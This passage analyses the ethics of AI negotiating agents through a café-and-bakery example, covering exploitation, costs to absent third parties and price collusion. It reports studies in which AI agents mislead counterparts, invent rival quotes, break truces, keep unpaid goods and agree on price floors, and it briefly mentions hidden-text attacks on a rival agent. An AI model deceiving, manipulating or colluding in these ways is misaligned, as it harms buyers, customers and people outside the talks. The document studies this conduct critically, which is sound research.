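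Deception ranges from an invented offer to a misleading opinion. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes a simulated negotiation in which a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 calls $1.95 a "fair price" for something it would sell for $1.29. This may not be a lie, since buyers expect sellers to praise their own prices, and American rules for lawyers are more tolerant of bluffs about a client's limit than of false statements of fact. But a buyer who takes "fair" to mean "close to cost" will pay more because of it. An invented quote from a rival bakery is much easier to call a lie, because Ben couldn't discount it as ordinary sales talk.

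Manipulation gets around someone's judgement and needn't involve saying anything false. In Project Deal, a participant called Rowan told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. While bargaining for a folding bike, the agent wiped an imaginary tear from its eye and explained how long it had been walking dusty trails. The seller's agent had asked for $75, the cowboy offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. The appeal to pity was shameless, but it was so obviously an act that it probably didn't get around anyone's judgement. It would be more troubling if an agent worked out which hardships would move the seller and told the same story in a believable voice. Attacks on the other side's agent, such as hidden text that makes it reveal its limit, bypass its judgement altogether.

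### Whether a deal can be worse than no deal

If Ana may buy her bread elsewhere, it is puzzling how she could wrong Ben by offering him something better than that. Philosophers call this the **non-worseness claim**. It holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them when

- you have a right not to deal with them at all,
- both of you gain from the deal,
- both of you consent to it, and
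- it harms nobody else.

The trade that brings the van at 05:00 fails the last condition because of the neighbours, so suppose instead that Ben keeps delivering at 08:00 and Ana only pays earlier. The joint surplus is then €750, and a price of €1,301 leaves Ben with €1 of it. Ana could have left him with the hotel and nobody would have blamed her. Compared with that outcome, Ben is €1 better off, Ana is €749 better off, and no one is worse off. On this argument, if Ana may walk away, she may also trade at €1,301.

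The main reply is that Ana has more than two options. She could also offer €1,675, which would give each of them a gain of €375. Her right to walk away protects her freedom to choose whom she trades with, but it doesn't obviously give her a right to any terms she likes once she decides to trade. The philosopher Joe Horton describes a case with the same structure. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and you can save one or both of them by letting it crush your arms. You may decline, because the sacrifice is enormous. But if you go in, it would be wrong to save only one when you could save both without further injury.

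The two cases aren't quite alike, because a fair price costs Ana something extra. But I find it hard to see why a smaller profit should excuse her the way losing her arms would.

Awkwardly, the reply implies that if Ana refuses to pay a fair price, she may walk away but would do wrong by offering €1,301, even though Ben would prefer the offer. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, a paper on sweatshops, accepts this and argues that people should sometimes allow a wrong because it does more good. Others conclude that walking away is worse than it looks. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* raises the possibility that people are too easy on themselves when they neglect the vulnerable, since exploitation often helps the vulnerable more than neglect does.

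*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* defends the opposite view, that many standard examples of exploitation aren't wrong, because the people in them validly consent. This argument relies heavily on consent. Ben's consent counts for less if Ana's agent lied to him, and perhaps also if his own agent consented for him without his knowing what it had conceded.

### How much negotiating agents lie, and whether it pays

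Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and salt. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some negotiations, only one agent knew the other's limit. Another model then rated the informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (keeping quiet without misleading anyone) to 4 (being helpful against its own interest).

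All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they had the extra information, so they mostly misled without quite lying. The uninformed agents tended to believe them, but the deception gained the informed agents little, and the uninformed side got 58 to 70% of the joint surplus. The uninformed agent usually opened with a price beyond what the other side could accept, because it didn't know that limit, while the informed agent made a more moderate opening offer and conceded more.

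When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit, it got better prices and became less honest. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, and buyers lost money, so the non-worseness claim can't be used to defend those deals. However, the result comes from a single small model, and the buyer's agent could have refused. The trained seller also seems to have relied more on aggressive offers than on its messages, so the fall in honesty and the gain in profit may be partly separate effects.

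Other studies also find frequent lying and a modest reward for it. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok-4, which still negotiated competitively. Agents that lied one standard deviation more than their counterparts took a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived by default. When given explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 did so more densely but didn't win more bids.

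Agents also lie in tests that aren't designed to measure honesty. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent manages a vending-machine business for a year and negotiates with its suppliers. In a version with several competing agents, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get better prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Futurism reported in February 2026 that an earlier Claude model had sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. No real supplier lost anything, but an agent that raises its price because a competitor is desperate is doing what Locke's anchor seller did.

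### Project Deal

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of Project Deal, a market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and together they listed more than 500 items. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants rated the results of all four runs before they learned which one was real. The real run was one of the two all-Opus runs and produced 186 deals.

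Because models were assigned to people at random, the two mixed runs allow a fairly clean comparison. The price estimates also draw on the all-Opus runs.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
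| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average item cost $20.05, so the price differences are about an eighth of the average price. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid it up from $60, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

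The participants barely noticed a difference between the two models' deals. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fairness scores are weaker evidence than they look. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus would have pushed the score one way when it sold and the other way when it bought, and the average would have stayed near 4 however unfair the deals were. The rankings don't have this problem, but participants ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a better lamp may not care about paying $2 more for it. On the other hand, participants could compare four versions of their results,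 while Ana would see only one.

Some participants had asked their agents to be friendly and others had told them to lowball. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. These comparisons are less reliable than those between models because people chose their own instructions, and friendly sellers may have had different things to sell.

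The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading small items with colleagues they would see again, using money from their employer. This doesn't undermine the finding that the stronger model got better prices, because both models represented the same kind of people, but it makes the more favourable findings hard to generalise. Colleagues may be generous when they rate each other's deals. Although 46% of the volunteers said they would pay for such a service, their answers are a poor guide to what people outside the company, such as a baker, would say. Nobody in this market was desperate, so we can't tell from it how agents treat desperate people.

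### When both sides have agents

One might expect exploitation to disappear once Ben has an agent too. His agent would know the going rate, wouldn't get tired or flustered, and could say no without embarrassment. That would bring the negotiation closer to Wertheimer's ideal market, where neither side profits from the other's ignorance or distress. Even a mediocre agent might greatly help someone who used to accept whatever a large customer offered.

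But the agents may be unequal, and Project Deal suggests that people can lose from this without realising it. Ben may be more exposed to this risk than Ana because he is the seller. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that changing the seller's model moved the average discount by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

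Ben can't reliably protect himself by buying the most capable model. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models got a slightly better share as buyer, 37.9% compared with 35.2%. Between companies, though, a model's maker was a better predictor of who would gain than its general ability. The format also mattered, since the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could exchange only numbers. A baker choosing an agent is unlikely to know any of this, and he won't learn it from one month's bread contract.

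The company running a market may know much more than either side. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which the grocery service Instacart showed different shoppers four prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Each shopper saw one price, and only the seller could see all four. Instacart said that its tests were random and used no personal data, and it soon ended them.

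This also makes it harder to identify the exploiter. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that people exploit someone only if they believed, or ought to have believed, that their gains wronged that person. Ana asked for a good price and may never learn that Ben was desperate, or that her agent noticed and lowered its offer. Candelon and colleagues use the term "functional innocence" for chains of decisions in which everyone involved can truthfully say they decided nothing. Under Ferguson's "ought to have believed" condition, Ana could still be responsible if she had good reason to suspect what her agent was doing, but a price that is good without being suspiciously low gives her very little reason.

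An agent also doesn't remove the weak bargaining position that made a bad deal attractive. If the hotel is Ben's only alternative, even an excellent negotiator can be forced down towards €1,500. An agent could help him more by looking for other customers. If it finds a restaurant whose business would leave him €700 a month, he can refuse anything below €1,900 from Ana, however good her agent is.

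## Costs that fall on people who are absent from the talks

Unlike Ben, the people who live next to the café can't refuse a bad deal. If he and Ana agree that the van should come at 05:00, it will wake the neighbours without warning.

A **negotiation externality** is a harm or benefit that a deal brings to people absent from the talks. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 2021, when the European Union accused Volkswagen and BMW of agreeing to delay technology that reduces diesel emissions. The delay saved the carmakers money, while the public faced higher healthcare costs and had less access to cleaner cars.

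Zhang and colleagues do not count everyone outside the talks as an absent party. They exclude constituents, such as the members of a trade union, because a negotiator represents them. If Ana owned the café with her sister, the sister would be a constituent, since the agent would be bargaining for both of them, even if it did so badly. Zhang and colleagues also exclude onlookers, who have nothing at stake, such as a customer who overhears Ana complaining about bread prices. The residents are absent parties because they have a stake and, although Ana may well like them, nobody in the talks has the job of speaking for them.

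### The café's four packages once the residents count

Here are the main packages again, with the residents' loss added. The totals are the same at any price.

| Terms | Joint surplus | Effect on residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, 60 days (current contract) | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 05:00, 60 days | 800 | −500 | 300 |
| 08:00, 10 days | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 05:00, 10 days | 1,150 | −500 | 650 |

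Ana and Ben do best with early delivery and early payment. If we count everyone's interests, the best package has early payment but keeps the van at 08:00.

*Dealmaking*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports Max Bazerman's advice that negotiators should ask whether a deal brings a net gain to society, and not abandon it merely because it harms someone. The package in the last row, early delivery with early payment, passes that test because its total is 250 higher than under the current contract. But early payment adds 350, while early delivery subtracts 100 (600 for Ana, less 200 for Ben and 500 for the residents), so the total doesn't show that early delivery causes a net loss. To detect this, an agent would have to check each term separately, or compare the package with the best available alternative and not just with the old contract. Checking terms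 separately doesn't always work, since some terms only make sense together, like the bread and pastries that shared a van.

The van comes at dawn because of logrolling, since Ben wouldn't agree to that time without early payment. If a clumsy agent had missed this trade, the residents would have slept undisturbed. An agent that cared about Ben as much as about Ana would still have woken them, because the trade is good for both. So neither skill at creating value nor kindness to the counterpart protects the residents, and in this case both make them worse off.

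The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could negotiate such harms away if bargaining took no money or effort. The dawn delivery is worth €400 a month to Ana and Ben together, but 50 households would each lose €10 a month from it. The residents could therefore offer Ana and Ben €450 a month to keep the van at 08:00, and everyone would be better off. But nobody is going to go door to door collecting €9 from each household, and many residents would resent having to pay for sleep they already get for free.

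### Parasitic deals

In a **parasitic deal**, some or all of the gains to the parties at the table come from losses to absent parties. James Gillespie and Max Bazerman named these deals in a 1997 article, *Parasitic Integration: Win-win agreements containing losers*. Bazerman also uses "parasitic value creation" for negotiators' habit of focusing on what those at the table can gain and overlooking the effects on everyone else.

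The Program on Negotiation describes a case from a book by Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel. The drug company Merck sold two effective but slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept making them for Ovation under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. Merck could have raised the prices itself, but it would have attracted bad publicity. Both companies apparently gained from the sale, and the extra money came from whoever paid for the drugs.

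Bazerman, Neeru Paharia and two colleagues modelled an experiment on this case. People were more forgiving when the original owner sold the product to a second firm that raised the price than when the owner raised the price itself, even though the second firm's increase was much larger. Another group, who saw both versions side by side, found the indirect increase objectionable. Leaving a harmful act to a pair of software agents might also make it look milder, although the experiment didn't test that.

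The definition should be applied with some restraint, because read literally it makes ordinary competition parasitic. If Ana moves her order from another bakery to Ben's, the other bakery loses money and Ben gains it. Zhang and colleagues likewise include excluded suppliers among the outsiders whom a contract can hurt. But an excluded supplier usually had a chance to make an offer, and customers benefit when suppliers compete. The residents had no such chance and don't get cheaper bread. An agent that gave every excluded supplier's loss the same weight as the residents' lost sleep could hardly agree to any contract.

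### Experiments in which helping outsiders was free

People sometimes sacrifice outsiders for money. Zhang and colleagues asked whether negotiators neglect outsiders even when helping them costs nothing. They ran four experiments with 458 students recruited at a German university.

The students played managers of trading posts who had to agree on deliveries of eight goods. Each good had five possible settings, running from one side's favourite to the other's, and the settings also affected outside trading posts that took no part in the talks. The payoffs in the second experiment show how the researchers made help free. These are the total points for four of the goods, depending on which negotiator, A or B, gets their way completely:

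| | Negotiators, if A wins | Negotiators, if B wins | Outsiders, if A wins | Outsiders, if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 480 | 320 | 280 | 280 |
| Amber | 320 | 480 | 280 | 280 |
| Stone | 280 | 280 | 320 | 480 |
| Iron | 280 | 280 | 480 | 320 |

A should win on wood and B on amber, which is ordinary logrolling and makes no difference to the outsiders. Stone and iron each give the negotiators a fixed 280 points to divide. A and B get 280 each whether A takes the iron and B the stone or the reverse, but the outsiders get 960 points in the first case and 640 in the second. The other four goods repeat the pattern.

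The negotiators' combined score over all eight goods could range from 2,400 to 3,040, as could the outsiders'. Choosing settings at random would give each group an average of 2,720. The 31 pairs in this experiment averaged 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the outsiders. They achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a random deal for themselves and about 6% for the outsiders, a gain small enough to be luck.

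The students had the outsiders' payoffs on paper, whereas they had to work out their counterpart's priorities by talking. The researchers had even told them that they might be invited back in six months to negotiate with the outsiders, who would know what the students had agreed.

Zhang and colleagues call this gap the **proximity effect**. The results of all four experiments, in points, were:

| | Useful trades with the counterpart | Useful trades with outsiders | Gap |
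|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online, no live counterpart (76 people) | 3,441 | 3,325 | 117 |
| 2. Face to face (62 people) | 2,836 | 2,741 | 95 |
| 3. Outsiders lose when negotiators gain | 4,471 | 4,173 | 298 |
| 3. Outsiders gain when negotiators gain | 4,524 | 4,461 | 63 |
| 4. No prompt about outsiders | 2,079 | 1,814 | 266 |
| 4. Prompt about outsiders | 2,091 | 1,921 | 170 |

The gaps aren't comparable between experiments because the columns show different things. In the second and fourth experiments, they show the negotiators' points and the outsiders' points. In the first and third, they show everyone's points added together for two separate sets of participants. The payoffs allowed one set to make valuable trades with their counterparts and the other to make equally valuable trades with the outsiders. If participants cared equally about their counterparts and the outsiders, the two totals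 would match.

The first experiment is the weakest evidence. Its participants wrote offers to an imaginary counterpart, and the gap only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

The third, with 210 students, tested whether it matters how the outsiders' interests align with the negotiators'. Under **negative dependence**, the outsiders lose when the negotiators gain, while under **positive dependence** they gain together. The researchers ensured that helping the outsiders took no points from the negotiators in either case, so negotiators who looked only at their own points would have had no reason to treat the cases differently. The students did, however. The gap was 298 points under negative dependence, while the remaining gap of 63 points under positive dependence was not statistically significant.

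Their offers during the talks show the same thing. The researchers scored these from −16 to +16 for how well they traded less important goods for more important ones. When the useful trades were with outsiders, pairs averaged 7.05 under positive dependence and 0.41, or hardly any trading, under negative dependence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the students could look after outsiders but mostly weren't motivated to. That seems broadly right, though a payoff table may also be harder to read when the outsiders' interests run opposite to your own.

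The residents lose from the early van, while Ana's commuters, who want fresh bread at dawn, gain from it. If Ana and Ben behaved like the students, they would consider the commuters but overlook the residents.

In the fourth experiment, the outsiders always lost when the negotiators gained. Before the talks, half of the 55 pairs answered four questions about possible future dealings with the outsiders, such as how today's decisions might affect the outsiders' later behaviour. The other pairs answered questions about the goods. Among the pairs asked about future dealings, the outsiders' score rose by 107 points, and the gap between negotiators and outsiders shrank by about a third.

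According to the paper's abstract, this prompt improved outcomes for all parties. But the negotiators' own gain was only 12 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.73). The result is still good for the outsiders, because helping them didn't make the negotiators worse off. However, the questions appealed to self-interest as much as to conscience, since they asked students to think of the outsiders as people who might matter to them one day. That is a weak reason to spare someone who can never do anything for you in return.

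Zhang and colleagues also call the neglect irrational, which is too strong. Students could win vouchers for negotiating well, so a student who cared only about winning one had no reason to help or hurt the outsiders. Such indifference would produce the near-random score that the outsiders got in the second experiment.

The researchers pooled the experiments and estimate that negotiators realised about 10% more of the available potential with each other than with outsiders. The effect is modest, and the participants were students in their twenties playing a game with imaginary trading posts. Business people who deal with real neighbours might behave better, or worse if helping the neighbours meant giving something up. The experiments also involved benefits of different sizes, whereas a van at 05:00 is a burden. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more selfish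 when they negotiated over burdens.

### Contracts that take money from a future competitor

An absent party may not exist yet when the others sign. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (Aghion and Bolton, 1987) shows how a buyer and a seller can write a contract that takes money from a competitor who might enter the market later.

Suppose sandwiches are worth €1,000 a month to Ana and cost Ben €500 to make. Nobody else makes them now, but a new kitchen may open nearby next year. Its cost of making them is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €1,000.

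Without a contract, there is an even chance that the kitchen can make the sandwiches for less than €500. If it can, it charges just under €500 so that Ben can't match it, and Ana gains €500. Otherwise Ben has no competition, so he charges €1,000 and keeps the whole €500 gain. Ana and Ben each gain €250 on average.

Now suppose Ben offers Ana sandwiches at €750, with a fee of €500 if she buys them from someone else. The kitchen can win her order only by charging €250 or less, because she would also have to pay Ben the fee.

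| Expected monthly gain | No contract | With the exit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | €250 | €250 |
| Ben | €250 | €312.50 |
| New kitchen | €125 | €31.25 |
| Total | €625 | €593.75 |

Ana now pays €750 whatever happens, and Ben can give her part of his extra €62.50 by lowering the price and the fee together. All of their gain comes at the kitchen's expense. The combined gain of all three also falls, because a kitchen that could make the sandwiches for between €250 and €500 can't win the order, even though it would be cheaper than Ben.

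The size of the fee comes from maximising the joint surplus. If x is the highest price at which the kitchen can still win the order, then

expected joint surplus = 500 + x/2 − x²/1,000,

which is largest at x = 250. An agent that searched contract terms for the highest joint surplus could arrive at this fee without any notion of keeping anyone out. The two-year exclusive deal that Ben offered for the bread might do something similar to other bakeries.

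The waste occurs only if nobody revises the contract. If a kitchen with a cost of €400 opened, letting it make the sandwiches would create a gain of €100 a month, so Ana, Ben and the kitchen could agree on a lower exit fee. AI agents may make such renegotiation easier. The kitchen would still have to give up part of what it could have earned without the contract. But exit fees often have legitimate purposes. Ben might need one before he buys equipment for Ana's order, and the clause would look much the same.

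### Collusion between agents that set prices

**Collusion** means competitors keep their prices above the level competition would produce. The sellers benefit each other, while their customers, this time including Ana, are absent from the talks.

Suppose two bakeries each supply 20 cafés. The bread costs them €1,500 per café and they charge €1,800. They agree to raise the price to €2,000, and each loses two customers that valued the bread at only €1,900. Each bakery's profit rises from €6,000 to €9,000. The 36 cafés that still buy pay €7,200 more in total, and the four that stop buying lose €400 in total. Together the cafés lose €7,600, which is €1,600 more than the €6,000 the bakeries gain.

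Programs have been able to produce this outcome for some time. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the research back to the automated trading agents of the late 1990s and cites a 2016 study that found automatic repricing widespread on Amazon's marketplace. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) considers this less alarming than it sounds because such programs often need long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models don't have the same limits, so Fish and colleagues (2026) tested whether they would reach high prices without being told to collude. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), earlier work has found that they do, including under differently worded prompts,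 and that they may get there faster than the older programs.

More recent models can collude on prices very quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a pricing game in which three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price, each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One remarked in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

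Anthropic also counts the price-matching as collusion. Identical prices alone don't prove it, since sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. The relevant measure is how far those prices stay above cost. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

Agents built on the same model tend to think alike, which presumably makes agreement easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. An agent that is less patient than the other has more reason to undercut it, which makes high prices harder to sustain. Real markets have many such differences, so laboratory results probably overstate the danger to customers somewhat. But companies are already handing pricing decisions to AI. Delta Air Lines, for instance, has announced that it uses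 generative AI to set part of its domestic fares.

In a vending-machine simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would share a busy street in San Francisco, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which betrayed the other sellers but benefited customers. Breaking a promise usually counts against an agent, but a model that scores badly for reliability may do less harm when the promise was to overcharge outsiders.

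Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the following month, reports that three newer models didn't collude. This is encouraging, but it comes from only four competitive games. All three models also deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, so the low prices are weak evidence of scruples.

Tuning agents can also produce unintended collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote pricing agents' instructions. The agents found stable ways to keep prices high without explicit coordination, and these strategies carried over to markets they had not seen. A shopkeeper who used such a tool to improve profits could end up in a cartel without having spoken to a competitor.

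Collusion can also arise between companies that don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* cites work from 2026 on "vertical tacit collusion", in which an online marketplace and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers are harmed through their own agents, even though the marketplace and sellers haven't agreed on anything.

*CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to keep agents cooperating, warns that cooperation can be undesirable when the agents disregard others, and gives collusion as an example. An agent that is good at keeping a bargain with Ben is also well suited to keeping a price agreement with another café.

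### Whether negotiating models spare absent parties

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models spare absent parties when they negotiate. The price-setting studies come closest, but they measure harm to customers without giving the agents an equally good option that avoids it. Negotiation tests generally focus on other questions, such as whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, which Liang and Xu treat as central. An agent could score full marks by that standard while harming people outside the talks.

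Some evidence comes from coding rather than negotiation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that when coding agents did each other unreviewed favours on tasks designed with a trap, 43.7% of the favours harmed an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, but by default the agents didn't know about the harm.

AI models also don't always help others, even when helping has no downside for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group and gave each copy some information that the others needed. Sharing carried no penalty, and the sender kept the information too. Every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect cooperation would have produced, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

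Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unwilling or incompetent. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request, but 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. So it could do the work but often didn't pass on what others needed. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem. These are 2025 models, and they let down members of their own group despite instructions to help them. Such models would probably not take more trouble over strangers whom nobody had mentioned, but the experiment doesn't test that.

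The students' results don't transfer directly to AI agents. Zhang and colleagues traced the neglect mainly to motivation, and a model's motivation depends on its training and instructions. A model might take more care over outsiders than a student does because its developers trained it to avoid harm, or it might take less because its prompt mentions only its principal's points. It would also easily read a payoff table with eight goods.

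Running the same game with language models would be fairly easy. An agent acting only for its principal would have no reason to help or harm the outsiders, so their score should be near 2,720. A score well above that would suggest that the model gives outsiders some weight when doing so doesn't hurt its principal. Researchers could then add the four questions from the last experiment to the model's prompt and see whether the score rises.

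Even a high score wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to Ana's neighbours. Leaving the van at 08:00 costs her and Ben €400 a month, while none of the students had to give up anything for the outsiders. People who neglect outsiders when helping requires no sacrifice will probably neglect them when it does, but those who help may stop once they have to give something up.

The students also knew exactly who the outsiders were and how much each of them stood to lose. But if nobody has told Ana's agent that people live next door, it can't consider their interests, however much weight it would have given them.

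Even when a harm is known, the agent may not tell the people who suffer it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the materials on AI agents it examined, but the people affected were rarely notified or given a way to challenge what the agent had done. Ana can switch her agent off if she dislikes the contract, but a neighbour who wants the van to come later may not know that an agent arranged it.

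## Ways to give other people's interests a place in the objective

The residents can't take part in the talks, so their sleep affects the contract only if the agent's objective takes it into account. Ben can refuse a bad deal, but refusing gets him no more than the hotel would pay. A designer could try to get a better result for Ben or the residents, but a method that works for Ben may do nothing for the residents.

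### Five designs applied to the café

When the price can vary, early payment is an easy decision because it adds 350 to the joint surplus whatever time the van comes and doesn't affect the residents. The agent must then choose between delivery at 05:00, with a joint surplus of 1,150 and a loss of 500 to the residents, and delivery at 08:00, with a joint surplus of 750 and no loss. It must also set the price, which divides the joint surplus between Ana and Ben.

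The table shows what the agent would do if it knew Ben's limit and could make him one final offer. It leaves out the extra euro or so Ben would need to prefer Ana to the hotel.

| Objective | Delivery | Price | Ana | Ben | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's surplus alone | 05:00 | €1,500 | 1,150 | 0 | −500 |
| Linear weights: 0.9 on Ben, 0 on residents | 05:00 | €1,500 | 1,150 | 0 | −500 |
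| Linear weights: 0.9 on Ben, 0.9 on residents | 08:00 | €1,300 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash product of Ana's and Ben's surpluses | 05:00 | €2,075 | 575 | 575 | −500 |
| Ana's surplus, with no delivery before 08:00 | 08:00 | €1,300 | 750 | 0 | 0 |

In the fifth design, the agent asks Ana, who could pick any of these results. None of the objectives in the table both gives Ben a fair share and lets the residents sleep. An agent could do both by combining the Nash product with the limit on delivery times. The van would then come at 08:00, the price would be €1,675, and Ana and Ben would gain 375 each.

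### Why a weight on Ben's interests doesn't get him a fair share

It may seem odd that an agent can value Ben's gains at 90% of Ana's and still leave him with nothing. Write J for the joint surplus. Whatever part of J Ben doesn't get goes to Ana, so

S_P + a × S_C = J − (1 − a) × S_C.

If a is below 1, every euro that Ben keeps lowers the objective by 1 − a. At a = 0.9 that is only ten cents, but it is enough to make the agent try to get the euro for Ana. At a = 1 every price scores the same, and above 1 the agent gives Ben as much as it can. No value of a makes the agent aim for an even split.

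The weight matters more when the price is fixed. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to keep it at €2,000. Dawn delivery without early payment gives Ana 800 and Ben nothing, while dawn delivery in exchange for early payment gives her 650 and him 500. If a is the weight on Ben's gain, the agent prefers the exchange when 650 + 500a is greater than 800, which is when a is above 0.3.

It also matters if the agent doesn't know Ben's limit. Suppose it can make one offer for the dawn package, which is worth up to €2,650 to Ana, and thinks Ben's lowest price is equally likely to be anything from €1,150 to €2,650. A low offer might lose the deal, which would hurt Ben as well as Ana, so an agent that cares about him offers more. Its best offer is

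price = 1,150 + 1,500 / (2 − a).

The agent's offer is €1,900 with no weight on Ben, €2,150 with a weight of 0.5 and about €2,514 with a weight of 0.9. If his real limit is €1,500, he gains €400, €650 or about €1,014. A linear weight can therefore help Ben a lot, but only while the agent is unsure of his limit. As agents get better at working out what the other side will accept, the offers of an agent that gives the other side weight move towards those of a selfish agent.

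The Nash product doesn't have this weakness, because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats it as a precise target for AI negotiators and criticises the usual practice of training models on records of human negotiations. On one standard set of such records, widely used models achieved almost none of the possible joint surplus.

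The Nash product is a poor way to include the residents' interests. If they count as a third party, their gain at 08:00 is zero, so the product is zero at every price and can't rank the deals. If Ana and Ben can pay them, the product is largest when the van comes at 08:00 and each of the three parties gets €250 a month. The residents would then be paid for a bread contract that they did nothing to create and that doesn't disturb them. The formula suits people who produce a gain together, but the residents mainly need protection from a loss.

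### How much weight the residents need

For an agent that maximises the joint surplus plus b times the effect on residents, the two deals score

05:00: 1,150 − 500b
08:00: 750.

The later van scores higher when 500b is more than 400, so b must be above 0.8. The threshold is the same for an agent that takes the whole joint surplus for Ana.

Now suppose the agent splits the joint surplus evenly and maximises Ana's half. The scores become 575 − 500b for the dawn delivery and 375 for the later van, so the later van wins once b is above 0.4. The residents' loss has less to outweigh because the agent ignores Ben's half of the €400 that the dawn delivery creates, not because it cares more about the residents. If the agent also gives Ben's half a weight of a, the threshold becomes 0.4 × (1 + a). Giving Ben's interests more weight can therefore lead the agent to choose the dawn delivery, which is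 worse for the residents.

These thresholds assume that the agent correctly estimates the residents' loss at €500, or €10 for each of 50 households. An agent with b = 1 that estimates €7 per household puts the total loss at €350, which is less than €400, so it sends the van at dawn.

### Fixed limits, and asking Ana

A side constraint avoids the need to estimate the loss in each negotiation, because whoever writes the rule has already made a judgement. But the agent will go right up to the limit. Suppose the rule is "no deliveries before 06:00", and costs and benefits change at a constant rate between 08:00 and 05:00. The agent would schedule the van for 06:00, which adds €267 to the joint surplus and costs the residents €333.

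Rules also block some good deals. A ban on early vans would apply even on an industrial estate where nobody sleeps, or if early bread were worth so much that Ana could pay every household more than it lost. Allowing early vans where residents agree would help, but somebody would have to ask the residents.

Asking Ana is easier. If she and Ben split the gains, the dawn van is worth €200 a month to her. Her agent could tell her that getting this money means unloading crates under her neighbours' windows at five in the morning. She would at least have to consider the choice, which she can avoid by just telling an agent to get a good deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes asking before exceeding the principal's authority among an agent's duties.

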